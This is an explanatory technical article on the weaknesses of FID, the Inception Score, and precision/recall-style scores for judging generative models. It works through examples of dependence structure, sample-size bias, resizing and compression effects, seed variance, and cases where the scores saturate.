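# The limits of FID and precision/recall for judging generative models, and how to check the structure they miss

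## What these scores are meant to judge

A generative model, or generator, produces new samples meant to follow the distribution of a set of real data. For example, it can produce faces of people who don't exist after training on photographs of faces, or rows for made-up patients after training on a table of gene measurements. Some of this output is for people to look at, but much of it stands in for real data. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) lists enlarging a data set and keeping sensitive records private among the goals. For images, the usual tools for judging the quality of the output are the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and a pair of scores, precision and recall. Each compares a large batch of generated images with a large batch of real ones, using numbers that a pretrained neural network computes from every image.

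### Why single samples are not enough

A distribution describes how often each kind of sample occurs. If the training set has as many dogs as cats, a generator that makes three dogs for every cat has the wrong distribution, however good each animal looks, as Kim, Kwon and Uh (2023) point out in *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models*. The error is in the proportions across the batch, so it can't be seen in any single image.

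A generator can pass a sample-by-sample check without learning anything. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives the example of a lookup table that stores training images and returns them. Its samples look convincing because they are real photographs, but it is a poor model because it gives very low probability to real images outside the table.

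Collapse is the more common failure in practice. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated samples from real ones. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) describes generators that end up producing the same output every time. It attributes this to the discriminator processing each example separately, so that its feedback does not push the outputs apart. The paper proposes letting the discriminator compare several examples at once. An evaluator who checks images one at a time can miss collapse for the same reason.

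Looking at more images is of limited help. Salimans and colleagues asked online annotators to tell generated handwritten digits from real ones, and the annotators were right in 52.4% of 2,000 votes, where guessing would give 50%. The generated digits were almost indistinguishable from real ones, but the test didn't measure whether the generator draws sevens as often as ones. The results also depended on the set-up, since annotators who got feedback on their mistakes became much harsher judges. And a person can inspect only a tiny fraction of the possible images, so, as Theis and colleagues argue, they may not notice when a generator covers only a small part of them.

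### From pixels to features

Comparing two batches automatically requires a measure of how close two images are, and pixel distance is a bad one. Theis and colleagues cut a window of 28 by 28 pixels from each of 50,000 small photographs, then slid the window diagonally, one pixel at a time. In one example, after a shift of two pixels, the nearest match by pixel distance was a different photograph, though the image looked almost the same.

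A feature network avoids this problem. It is a pretrained network that turns each image into a vector of numbers, and the scores are computed from these vectors. FID uses Inception-v3 (Inception for short), a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Inception produces 2,048 numbers per image, and two photographs of the same breed of dog should have similar vectors even if the dogs stand in different places.

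Once every image is a vector, ordinary statistics apply, and the scores need only a few of them.

- The mean is the average of a variable over the batch, such as the average height of a group of people.
- The marginal distribution is the distribution of one variable taken alone, such as the share of faces that wear glasses, whoever wears them.
- The covariance of two variables is positive when they tend to rise together, as height and weight do, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. A covariance matrix holds this number for every pair of variables, with each variable's own variance on the diagonal.

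Most evaluations try to measure two qualities, fidelity and diversity. Fidelity is how realistic each sample is, so a smeared truck has low fidelity. Diversity is how much of the real data's variety the samples cover. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (Fox, Swarup and Adiga, 2025) illustrates both with a data set of sports cars and pickup trucks. A generator that never draws a truck lacks diversity, and one that draws vehicles resembling neither kind lacks fidelity. In the paper's third case, which is easier to overlook, the generator repeatedly draws the same average sports car and the same average truck. Both kinds are present and every vehicle looks plausible, but there is no variation within each kind.

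### Two senses of "structure"

People complain that generated data gets the structure wrong, and they mean two different things by it.

Object structure is whether the parts of a depicted thing have the right shape, number and arrangement. A cat with five legs, for example, has the wrong number of parts. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of visible errors in generated images, separates miscounts of small parts (fingers, teeth, wheels) from anatomical errors such as an extra leg or a missing head. *MagicMirror* (2025) has a category for hands with an abnormal number of fingers or impossible joint angles.

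Better generators still make such errors. *ImagenWorld* (2026) lists distorted human figures among the recurring mistakes of image generators and describes suppressing visible errors as an open problem even for the strongest models. The *Diagnose-to-Generate* (2026) data set contains images from four generators, including Google's Nano Banana Pro, with boxes drawn around the defects. Its prompts favour jointed bodies and objects in contact because these expose structural errors, so the data set gives little indication of how often ordinary prompts produce errors.

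Dependence structure is how variables vary together across the data. If two genes rise together in real patients, they should rise together in generated ones. Errors in this structure may not be visible in a row of gene measurements the way a wrong number of legs is visible in an image. Riasat (2026), in *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails*, gives a simple example with two variables. Each follows the same bell curve in the real and the generated data, but their correlation is ρ in the real data and −ρ in the generated data. The generated data passes every check on one variable at a time. But a regression of one variable on the other has slope ρ in the real data and −ρ in the generated data. If ρ is positive, an analyst working from the generated data would wrongly report that one gene falls as the other rises.

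A generator can get either kind of structure wrong while getting the other right. Suppose 100 real photographs show 50 adult cats, all with collars, and 50 kittens, all without. Two generators each produce 100 images of cats.

| | Legs per cat | Adults | Cats with a collar | Adults with a collar | Covariance of "adult" and "collar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | +0.25 |
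| Generator A | 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Generator B | 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | +0.25 |

The last column shows the covariance of "adult" and "collar", each coded as 1 or 0, which is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. For the real photographs that is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Generator A gets the object structure and both marginal distributions right, but it puts the collars on the kittens, which reverses the relation between the variables. Generator B keeps the relation exactly but gets the object structure wrong, because it gives every cat a fifth leg.

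Generator B's error would show up if somebody counted legs and added the count as a variable. Much of the trouble with automatic scores arises because a feature network replaces the variables a person would choose with ones it learned for another task. Only testing can show whether those include anything like "number of legs". *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) puts it strongly, calling Inception agnostic to features unrelated to ImageNet.

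Kim and colleagues built a version of Generator A from real photographs. They drew three sets of 10,000 celebrity portraits, each with the same number of men, of women and of people in glasses. Only men wore glasses in sets A and B, and only women did in set C. They used CLIP, a network that matches images to text, to measure how strongly each portrait showed each of 20 attributes. When they compared attributes one at a time, the average divergence was 1.52 between A and B and 1.51 between A and C, so these averages did not reveal the swap. For the pair "men" and "eyeglasses", the divergence was 5.68 between A and B and 251.34 between A and C. No test of realism could have detected the difference, since every image was a real photograph. The experiment does not show that FID would miss such a swap, because FID compares covariances of features as well as means and so could in principle detect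 it.

### Where the scores came from

The first widely used automatic score was the Inception Score, which Salimans and colleagues proposed in 2016 as a substitute for human annotators. The Inception classifier gives each generated image x a probability p(y|x) for every label y. If the image shows a recognisable object, the probability should pile up on few labels. Over the whole batch, the average p(y) should spread across many labels, because the images should vary. The score is

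exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. With ten equally common classes and a fully confident classifier the score is 10. If every image gets the same label probabilities, it is 1.

That formula doesn't use real images, so a generator that had memorised one perfect picture per class would get the highest possible score. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID to fix this. FID is the distance between two Gaussians, one fitted to the Inception features of the real images and one to those of the generated images. It therefore depends only on the mean and covariance of each batch's features, and a lower score is better. Heusel and colleagues tested it by damaging face photographs in six ways: adding Gaussian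 noise, blurring, adding black rectangles, swirling, adding black and white specks, and mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage in every case, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way. Because the swirl bends shapes, its result shows that FID does react to distorted geometry when the distortion is strong enough and affects the whole batch.

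FID cannot distinguish a generator that misses part of the data from one that produces images outside it. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, showed this first with real images alone. They took five of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, as the reference, and compared it with batches containing the first class, the first two, and so on up to all ten. FID fell until the batch held the same five classes as the reference, then rose. The batch missing one class and the batch with one extra class got similar FIDs.

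Trained generators behaved the same way. Sajjadi and colleagues compared two GANs trained on handwritten digits, both with a FID of 49. One drew clean digits but only some of the ten, while the other drew all ten badly. A separate digit classifier confirmed both differences. Its labels for the first generator's output left out some digits, and its average confidence was 96.7% on the first generator's output and 88.6% on the second's. A second pair of digit generators, with FIDs of 32 and 29, differed in the same way. So did a pair trained on faces, with FIDs of 65 and 62, where one produced reasonable faces but too many dark pictures and the other produced more varied pictures with more visible flaws. Which generator is better depends on the use, and FID does not help choose between them.

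They reported two quantities. Precision measures how much of the generated distribution could have come from the real one, and recall measures how much of the real distribution could have come from the generator. In this first version the two formed a curve, because some differences between the distributions can be counted against either precision or recall. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) reduced the curve to the two numbers now in common use. Precision became the share of generated samples inside the estimated region of the real data, and recall became the share of real samples inside the estimated region of the generated data. Both regions are estimated using nearest neighbours in feature space.

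Their comparison of four versions of StyleGAN, a face generator, shows what precision and recall add to FID. FID was clearly best for a version in which some faces had started to distort. It was almost equal for two other versions, although one produced good faces with less variety and the other produced plenty of variety but practically every face was broken. Precision was much lower for the version with broken faces, so it can expose bad object structure, at least when the damage is this severe.

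It is less clear what happens when the damage is milder or lies in the relations between attributes. In a comparison by Kim and colleagues, ProjectedGAN, a generator whose training favours matching the feature statistics of the real images, reached a FID of 5.45 on face photographs, with precision and recall both at 0.92. None of the eight entries had higher recall. Yet ProjectedGAN also generated babies with beards, and it ranked last on their measures of single attributes and of attribute pairs. Generators can also get position wrong. Lu and colleagues describe a generator of medical images that always puts the cancer cells in the centre, so a classifier trained on its output may learn the location instead of the disease.

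All three scores can indicate a perfect match between two sets of points that differ. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) constructs two plainly different pentagons of points in the plane for which precision and recall are both exactly 1 and the Fréchet distance, the formula used in FID, is exactly 0. Anyone interpreting these scores for a real generator therefore has to ask which errors would change each score and which would not.

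## Computing FID and reading the number

To compute FID, the evaluator chooses a set of real images to compare with the generated images, resizes every image, extracts 2,048 features from each, estimates a mean and a covariance matrix for each set, and calculates the score from these estimates. FID therefore depends only on the information that these steps preserve. Most of the steps leave room for choice, so two careful people can get clearly different scores for the same generator.

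### From images to means and covariances

The real images in the comparison form the reference set. Heusel and colleagues compared the entire training set with 50,000 generated images, which is still common. The choice of reference set affects which improvements lower the score. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) tracked FID on six data sets as sample quality improved. FID followed precision more closely on data sets whose images lie close together in feature space, such as the face photographs in FFHQ, and followed recall more closely when the images were widely scattered. Equal drops in FID on faces and on a mixed collection may therefore reflect different kinds of progress.

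Inception takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the evaluator has to resize everything to fit. Resizing can distort the FID, as the numbers below show. The evaluator then runs each image through the network and keeps the 2,048 values from the last pooling layer, just before the class labels.

The evaluator then computes the mean feature vector and the covariance matrix for each set. Each covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. The rest of the calculation uses only these statistics, not the individual images.

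Two distributions are the same only if the averages of a very large family of functions agree. For practical reasons, Heusel and colleagues used only the simplest of these averages, which give the mean and covariance. They then treated the features as Gaussian because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given mean and covariance, which roughly means that it assumes nothing else about the data. Real Inception features are not Gaussian, but the formula still gives a number for them.

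### The formula

Write m and C for the mean vector and covariance matrix of the generated features, and m_w and C_w for those of the real features. Then

FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr( C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^(1/2) ).

The first term is the squared distance between the two means, computed by summing the squared difference in each feature. It grows when a feature is on average stronger or weaker in the generated images than in the real ones.

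The second term compares the covariances. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ is a matrix square root, which gives C C_w when multiplied by itself. If the two covariance matrices are equal, the square root is C, so the bracket becomes C + C − 2C and the term is zero.

With a single feature, FID reduces to (m − m_w)² + (s − s_w)², the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. With many features, the spread can differ by direction, and the matrix term accounts for all directions.

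Geometrically, FID is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one Gaussian must move to turn it into the other. Because the distance is squared, doubling the difference between the means quadruples its contribution to the score. FID has no upper limit and no natural threshold for "good".

### A worked example with two variables

Suppose the real data has two variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Two generators match both means and both variances, but one produces uncorrelated variables and the other produces variables with a correlation of −0.8.

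For two such variables with correlation ρ, the data has variance 1 + ρ along the direction in which both rise together and 1 − ρ along the direction in which one rises as the other falls.

| | Variance where both rise together | Variance where one rises and the other falls |
|---|---|---|
| Real data, correlation 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Generated, correlation 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Generated, correlation −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

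All three covariance matrices share these two directions, so the trace term is simply the squared difference between standard deviations, added over the two directions:

- correlation 0.8 against 0: (√1.8 − 1)² + (√0.2 − 1)² = 0.117 + 0.306 ≈ 0.42
- correlation 0.8 against −0.8: (√1.8 − √0.2)² + (√0.2 − √1.8)² = 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6

The means contribute nothing, so these are the full distances. The reversed correlation, the case from Riasat, passes every check on one variable at a time, but its Fréchet distance is 1.6. Shifting one variable's mean by about 1.26 standard deviations would give the same distance.

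The Fréchet distance therefore responds to linear dependence in the space where the evaluator computes it. Weak correlations have very little effect, since a correlation of 0.1 against 0 gives only 0.005. FID uses the space of Inception features, which tend to reflect texture more than shape, rather than the variables an analyst cares about. A relation between two attributes affects FID only to the extent that those features encode both.

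### Sample size

A finite batch never gives the exact mean and covariance, and FID counts the estimation errors as differences between the distributions. The errors can't cancel out because a distance is never negative. Even two batches from the same source will have slightly different means, so the squared difference between them will be above zero.

Vashist and colleagues measured the effect by using real ImageNet training images in place of a generator's output. The reference was the full training set of 1.2 million images.

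| Real images in the batch | FID | FID × number of images |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.13 | 41,300 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 | 41,100 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 | 42,500 |

The images in every row come from the same source, yet the largest score is almost five times the smallest. The last column is nearly constant, so the score is close to 41,000 divided by the number of images, and almost all of it is sampling error. Vashist and colleagues also stress that a batch with less than 1% of the training set gets a score that people would take as very strong. FID therefore does not guard against a generator that returns stored training images.

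Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, explain the pattern. Call the true statistics I and the error in estimating them from N images ξ. The error averages to zero, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. FID is a curved function G of these statistics, so

G(I + ξ) ≈ G(I) + ξ G′(I) + ½ ξ² G″(I).

Averaging over many batches removes the middle term but not the last one, because ξ² is never negative. The average is therefore the true value plus a bias of about K/N.

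K depends on the generator, so using the same N for both models, the usual remedy, doesn't remove the bias from the comparison. When Chong and Forsyth plotted FID against 1/N for several GANs, they got straight lines with very different slopes. They also independently trained two GANs with the same architecture. The first had the better FID at one sample size, the second had the better FID at another, and the two were level at a third.

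This can favour the wrong model, as an experiment in *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) shows. Chen pulled 2,500 real feature vectors 10% of the way towards their mean, which made the batch less diverse but lowered its FID against other real features from 19.50 to 19.43. The contracted batch is the worse match, but its estimates are less noisy. The difference is tiny, so the result is a warning about comparing models with nearly equal FIDs.

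Chong and Forsyth remedy this by extrapolating to an infinite sample size. From a pool of 50,000 generated images, the evaluator computes FID for 15 subsets of different sizes N, fits a line to the scores against 1/N, and takes the line's value where 1/N is zero. For the ImageNet scores above, a line through the values for 10,000 and 50,000 images gives 0.03 at an infinite sample size, close to the correct value of about 0 for real images compared with real images.

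No formula can remove the bias entirely when the number of images is fixed. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves this by mixing two distributions, with a share α from one and 1 − α from the other. The average result of any estimator applied to n samples is a polynomial in α. The true FID contains a square root and isn't a polynomial in α, so the two must differ for some mixtures.

Chong and Forsyth's conclusion that no comparison at a finite sample size is reliable seems too strong for everyday use. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) computed FID for a series of settings for diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, using both 25,000 and 50,000 images. Scores from the smaller samples were higher by 0.66 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the ranking was identical. When the offset varies so little, changing the sample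 size will not reverse a gap of one or two points, though it may reverse a gap of 0.1.

FID depends on sample size, so scores computed at different sizes are hard to compare. With real radiology images, *M3-Score* (2026) found that changing the size of the reference set moved FID by about as much as replacing a good generator with a poor one. At a fixed size, FID was quite repeatable. With 100 images, its standard deviation over repeated draws was 3.6% of the mean, against 6.7% for the paper's proposed score. This repeatability doesn't rule out bias, because every draw of the same size is off in the same direction.

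The easiest safeguard is to score real images against other real images, using the same sample size and software. Chen did this for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, with only 200 images per set. Two disjoint sets of real photographs had an FID of 121.0, so the model's score of 130.8 with 25 sampling steps was not as bad as it looks.

### Resizing and compression

When a program shrinks an image, each new pixel should average over all the old pixels it replaces. If the program averages over too small an area, fine detail such as hair turns into jagged noise, called aliasing. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu found that the Python library PIL correctly widens this area the more an image is shrunk, while the popular FID programs for TensorFlow and PyTorch kept the area fixed.

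They measured the consequences on 1,024 by 1,024 pixel face images, both real ones from FFHQ and ones generated by StyleGAN2. "Bicubic" and "bilinear" are two ways of weighting the pixels in the average, while "nearest" keeps single pixels without averaging.

| Resizing method | Real faces, against the same faces resized with PIL bicubic | Generated faces, against real faces resized with PIL bicubic | Generated against real faces, this method for both |
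|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

The first column compares photographs with themselves, so every score in it should be zero. But with the PyTorch method, the photographs score worse than StyleGAN2's generated faces do under matched resizing.

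The middle column shows a mistake that is easy to make. Someone who downloads ready-made statistics for the real images but computes the generated features with other software gets 7.45, where consistent resizing gives 2.98. The last column shows that the choice of resizing method affects the score even when both sets are resized the same way. Methods that alias give slightly lower scores, probably because they destroy detail in which the two sets differ. On MetFaces, a set of faces from paintings and other artworks, the score fell from 65.32 with PIL bicubic to 55.09 with nearest.

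The method used to resize the training data also affects FID. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on faces reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, with three runs for each resizing method. Crude nearest-pixel reduction produced worse training data but a better (lower) average FID, 4.82 compared with 6.21 for careful bicubic reduction. They guess that the crude method discards information and so makes the generator's task easier.

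JPEG compression has an even larger effect. Parmar and colleagues saved real faces as JPEG files and scored them against lossless copies of the same pictures. At quality 100 the FID was 0.23, at quality 90 it was 6.08, and at quality 75, PIL's default, it was 20.96. People can hardly see the difference. At the time, recent methods typically differed by less than one point on this data set.

Compression can also lower the score. The photographs in a data set of churches were already JPEG files of quality 75, and StyleGAN2 had not fully learned to reproduce the compression artifacts. Parmar and colleagues measured an FID of 4.00 when they stored its output without loss, and 3.48, or 13% less, when they saved the same output as JPEG files of quality 87.

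These effects can change which model wins. In a comparison of StyleGAN2 variants trained on 2,000 faces, the model with the best FID depended on the resizing method, as did the best-scoring checkpoint of a model that turns horses into zebras. Parmar and colleagues recommend resizing with proper averaging at every stage and saving images in a lossless format. They also released a library, clean-fid, with matching statistics for common data sets. It helps to check whether one program produced all the scores in a published table, because differences of a point or two may mean nothing if some scores come from earlier papers.

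### Training and sampling seeds

Even with identical software and sample sizes, FID changes with the random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. The training seed determines the model's initial weights, the order of the training images and any noise added during training. The sampling seed determines the noise from which the trained model generates images.

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured both effects in *The FID Lottery*. They trained SiT-B/2, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures, 25 times on ImageNet with the same recipe. From each trained model they drew ten batches of 50,000 images, each with a different sampling seed, and computed each batch's FID against the training set. The resulting 250 scores, for what a paper would normally present as one model, ranged from 33.59 to 35.69.

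Drawing new images from a fixed model produced a standard deviation of 0.137 in FID. The average FIDs of the 25 trained models had a standard deviation of 0.438, 3.2 times as large. Many papers report an error bar from resampling a single model, which leaves out the main source of variation, the differences between trained models. Drawing more images from that model doesn't fix this.

To find out where the variation comes from, Dufour and colleagues varied one source of randomness in training at a time and held the others fixed. The standard deviation of FID was 0.336 when they varied the noise added during training, 0.294 when they varied the initial weights, and 0.221 when they varied the order of the images. They also trained 24 models with all three fixed. Tiny rounding differences between processors still made the weights differ by about 5 to 6%, but the standard deviation of FID was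 only 0.047.

Larger models and longer training lowered FID without making it relatively more stable. Across four model sizes and training lengths from 200,000 to 2 million steps, the standard deviation between training runs stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% of the average FID, with a median of 1.30%. From that median the paper derives a 95% margin for an average FID of F over N training runs:

± 0.0254 F / √N.

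For a model trained once with an FID of 15, the uncertainty is ±0.38. With 25 training runs, it falls to about ±0.08. Few groups have the computing power for that many runs, and the study itself took about 100,000 hours of computing on H100 processors.

The paper is inconsistent about how large an FID gap has to be to count as a real difference, giving 1.3% in one place, 2% in another and 3 to 4% in a third. The largest figure is right for two models trained once each, because both scores have random error. The standard deviation of the difference is √2 times 1.3%, so the 95% margin is about 3.6%. At an FID of 15, a gap of less than half a point is therefore inconclusive.

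Sampling settings can also change how the runs rank. Classifier-free guidance, a common one, pushes each image more strongly towards its class label but usually makes the images less varied. When Dufour and colleagues tuned it separately for each of the 250 combinations of seeds, the average FID fell from 34.7 to 7.4, and the relative spread between training runs fell from 1.26% to 0.67%. But eight of the 25 models moved by at least five places in the ranking, so a model chosen for its FID without guidance may not be the best one with it.

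On the same 25 models, retraining with a new seed and resampling with a new seed changed precision by about the same amount, but resampling changed recall more than three times as much as retraining did. Recall uses a region estimated from the generated images, so every new batch changes the region.

All of this comes from one family of models on one data set. The 1.3% is a reasonable first guess for other models or data sets, but the figure may be different for them.

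### Why FID can be zero for different distributions

If two sets of features have the same mean and covariance matrix, both terms of the formula are zero, whatever else differs. For example, with one variable, suppose the real data follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the generator outputs only −1 and +1, each half the time. The generator's output also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance is zero, even though the generator produces only two values and the real data has a continuous range.

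Chen proves that every distribution of features with a finite covariance, except a single point, has a different distribution at distance zero from it. If the real features are not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is an example. If they are Gaussian, an example can be built by starting at the mean and moving one standard deviation up or down along each principal direction of the covariance matrix, with a separate coin flip for each. The result has the same mean and covariance as the Gaussian but consists of finitely many points.

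Nonlinear dependence can disappear in the same way. Suppose the real data has two independent variables, each with a standard normal distribution. A generator draws the first variable correctly, then flips a fair coin to set the second equal to either the first or its negative. Each generated variable still has the right distribution, and their covariance is zero because the two cases cancel. The Fréchet distance is therefore zero, compared with 1.6 for the reversed correlation, even though the two generated variables always have the same absolute value.

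Chen also showed the effect with actual pixels. Starting from 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, Chen held Inception fixed and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to bring the mean and covariance of the images' features closer to those of an ImageNet reference set. The finished images still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for held-out real photographs. Repeating the experiment with CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for real images.

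Sampling error greatly inflates the real photographs' FID of 58.6. With 512 images and 2,048 features, the estimated covariance matrix has no variance in at least 1,537 directions. Those directions differ between two sets of real photographs, and FID counts that as a difference. Chen also scored the noise images against the same reference set used to optimise them, so they could also match its accidental quirks, an advantage the photographs lacked. The result therefore doesn't show that noise normally beats photographs. In a standard evaluation with 50,000 images, the real photographs would score far lower, as the 0.85 for real ImageNet images suggests, and Chen did not test whether optimised noise could still beat them.

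A further test by Chen avoids the shortage of images by working directly with feature vectors, using 2,500 per set, which is more than the number of features. Held-out real features from CIFAR-10 scored 19.5 against the reference, while an artificial two-cluster batch, rescaled to match the reference's mean and covariance exactly, scored 0.003. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the scores were 25.9 and 0.002. The artificial batch beats real data, rather than equalling it, because it again copies the reference's sampling error.

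Chen's fairest comparison removes that advantage too. It draws fresh samples from a fixed two-cluster distribution whose mean and covariance match those of CIFAR-10 features in general, rather than those of one batch. With 2,000 samples per set, this distribution scored 24.5 and real features scored 24.3. With 25,000 samples, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99. The wrong distribution no longer gets a better FID than the real features, but the scores are too close to distinguish the two, even with more data. Yet 2,000 samples are enough to tell them apart, since a test Chen proposes for detecting such differences did so in all 20 repetitions.

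Chen made the noise images by optimising the statistics that FID measures, so they don't show that ordinary generators produce such doubles by accident. The danger is greatest when someone trains a generator to lower FID directly. Switching to the best-known alternative, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), may not help. KID uses the same Inception features but also compares averages of products of three features, so it can detect some differences that FID cannot. In Chen's ImageNet experiment, however, KID was practically zero for both the real photographs and the noise.

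## Computing precision and recall and finding where they saturate

FID reduces each batch to a mean and a covariance matrix. Precision and recall instead keep every image as a separate point in feature space, and the distances between nearest neighbours determine which points count as close. This rule causes most of the failures described below.

### The algorithm

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues take equal numbers of real and generated images, usually 50,000 of each, and run them through VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. They keep the features from a late layer. Features from earlier layers worked worse, presumably because they depend more on exact spatial arrangement, and a finite set of photographs rarely contains two with nearly the same arrangement. The original method therefore loses some information about where things are in a picture.

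The rest is geometry:

1. For each real point, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real points. The usual choice is k = 3.
2. Put a ball with that radius around the point.
3. Treat all the balls together as the estimated region of the real data.
4. Test whether each generated point lies inside at least one ball. Precision is the share that do.
5. For recall, swap the two sets: put the balls around the generated points and test the real ones.

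Call the real points x₁ to x_N and the generated points y₁ to y_M, and write r(x) for the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. Then

precision = (1/M) × the number of y_j with ‖y_j − x_i‖ ≤ r(x_i) for at least one x_i

recall = (1/N) × the number of x_i with ‖x_i − y_j‖ ≤ r(y_j) for at least one y_j.

A small k leaves holes in the estimated region, and a large k extends it far beyond the data. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose k = 3 because it usually kept the scores away from 0 and 1.

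An isolated point gets a very large ball, because its neighbours are far away. To limit the damage, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed replacing precision with density and recall with coverage:

density = (1/(kM)) × the sum, over all y_j, of the number of real points' balls that contain y_j

coverage = (1/N) × the number of x_i whose ball contains at least one y_j.

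Density counts how many balls around real points contain each generated point, while precision only checks whether any do. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) points out that a generated point that lies only in an outlier's ball adds 1/k to the total, where precision would add 1. Density can exceed 1. Unlike recall, coverage uses balls around the real points only, because real data usually has fewer outliers than a generator's output.

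### An example on a line

Suppose there is a single feature and k = 1. The real points are 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the generated points are 5, 6 and 7.

| Real point | Distance to nearest real neighbour | Interval its ball covers | Generated points inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | none |
| 10 | 8 | 2 to 18 | 5, 6, 7 |

Precision is 3/3 = 1, although every generated point is at least 3 units from the nearest real one. The balls around the generated points all have radius 1 and together cover the interval from 4 to 8, which contains no real point, so recall is 0. Each generated point lies in exactly one real ball, so density is 3/(1 × 3) = 1. Coverage is 1/4 = 0.25, because only the ball around 10 contains any generated points.

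All of the apparent fidelity comes from the outlier at 10. If the evaluator removes it, precision and density both drop to 0 with no change to the generator. Density doesn't reduce the outlier's effect here because k is 1. With k = 2, density falls to 0.5 while precision stays at 1.

Generated outliers inflate recall in the same way. Naeem and colleagues set aside the most isolated eleventh of their StyleGAN images, which contained more distortions and odd content. As they put these images back, recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%. *GICDM* (2026) describes a different weakness in coverage. In high-dimensional spaces, a few points called hubs end up close to many others, so a few generated hubs can cover many real points.

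### What a perfect generator would score

A perfect generator can score well below 1 on precision and recall. When Naeem and colleagues drew both sets from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.67, while density was 1.06 and coverage was 0.97. A precision of 0.7 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 30% of the images are bad. No simple formula gives the expected precision of a perfect generator, because the balls overlap in complicated ways, so the evaluator has to measure it by scoring real data against real data.

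If equally many real and generated points come from the same distribution, the expected coverage for large sets is 1 − 1/2^k, regardless of the distribution or the number of features. This is because a real point's ball contains no generated point only if the point's k nearest neighbours in the combined set are all real, which has probability (1/2)^k. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 with 10,000 images per set, which gives an expected coverage of 0.969.

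Vashist and colleagues computed the scores at several values of k for a recent one-step image generator, using 10,000 generated and 10,000 ImageNet images. The last column adds the value from the formula.

| k | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Coverage expected for identical distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
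| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Precision almost doubles between k = 1 and k = 100 for the same images, so precision scores are comparable only if they use the same k. Coverage matches the perfect score at every k, so it can't detect a better generator, even though this one scores worse than several others on other measures.

Recall also varies more than precision and coverage between batches of generated images. If each real image passed or failed independently, the binomial formula would give the score's spread across batches. For the models that Dufour and colleagues trained, the spread was 2.1 times the binomial value for recall, 1.3 times for precision and 0.8 times for coverage.

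### Three tests with known answers

Vashist and colleagues tested the scores on sets where the right answer is clear. They also propose a rival measure, which gave them a reason to look for cases where the older scores fail.

Their pentagon example is small enough to check by hand. The real points are the five corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the centre. The generated points are the centre and the corners of a second pentagon, turned by 36 degrees and about 12% larger. With k = 1, every real ball has a radius of 1.18, the side length of the real pentagon. The centre lies inside all five balls and each outer corner lies inside two, so precision is 1 and density is (5 + 5 × 2)/6 = 2.5. Recall and coverage are also 1. The added centre point offsets the second pentagon's larger size and makes the covariances equal, so the Fréchet distance is 0.

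The scores in this example are high because there are so few points. If many points filled in the two outlines, the balls would shrink and the scores would fall. Real evaluations could have the same problem, since 50,000 images are also very few for a space with 2,048 dimensions.

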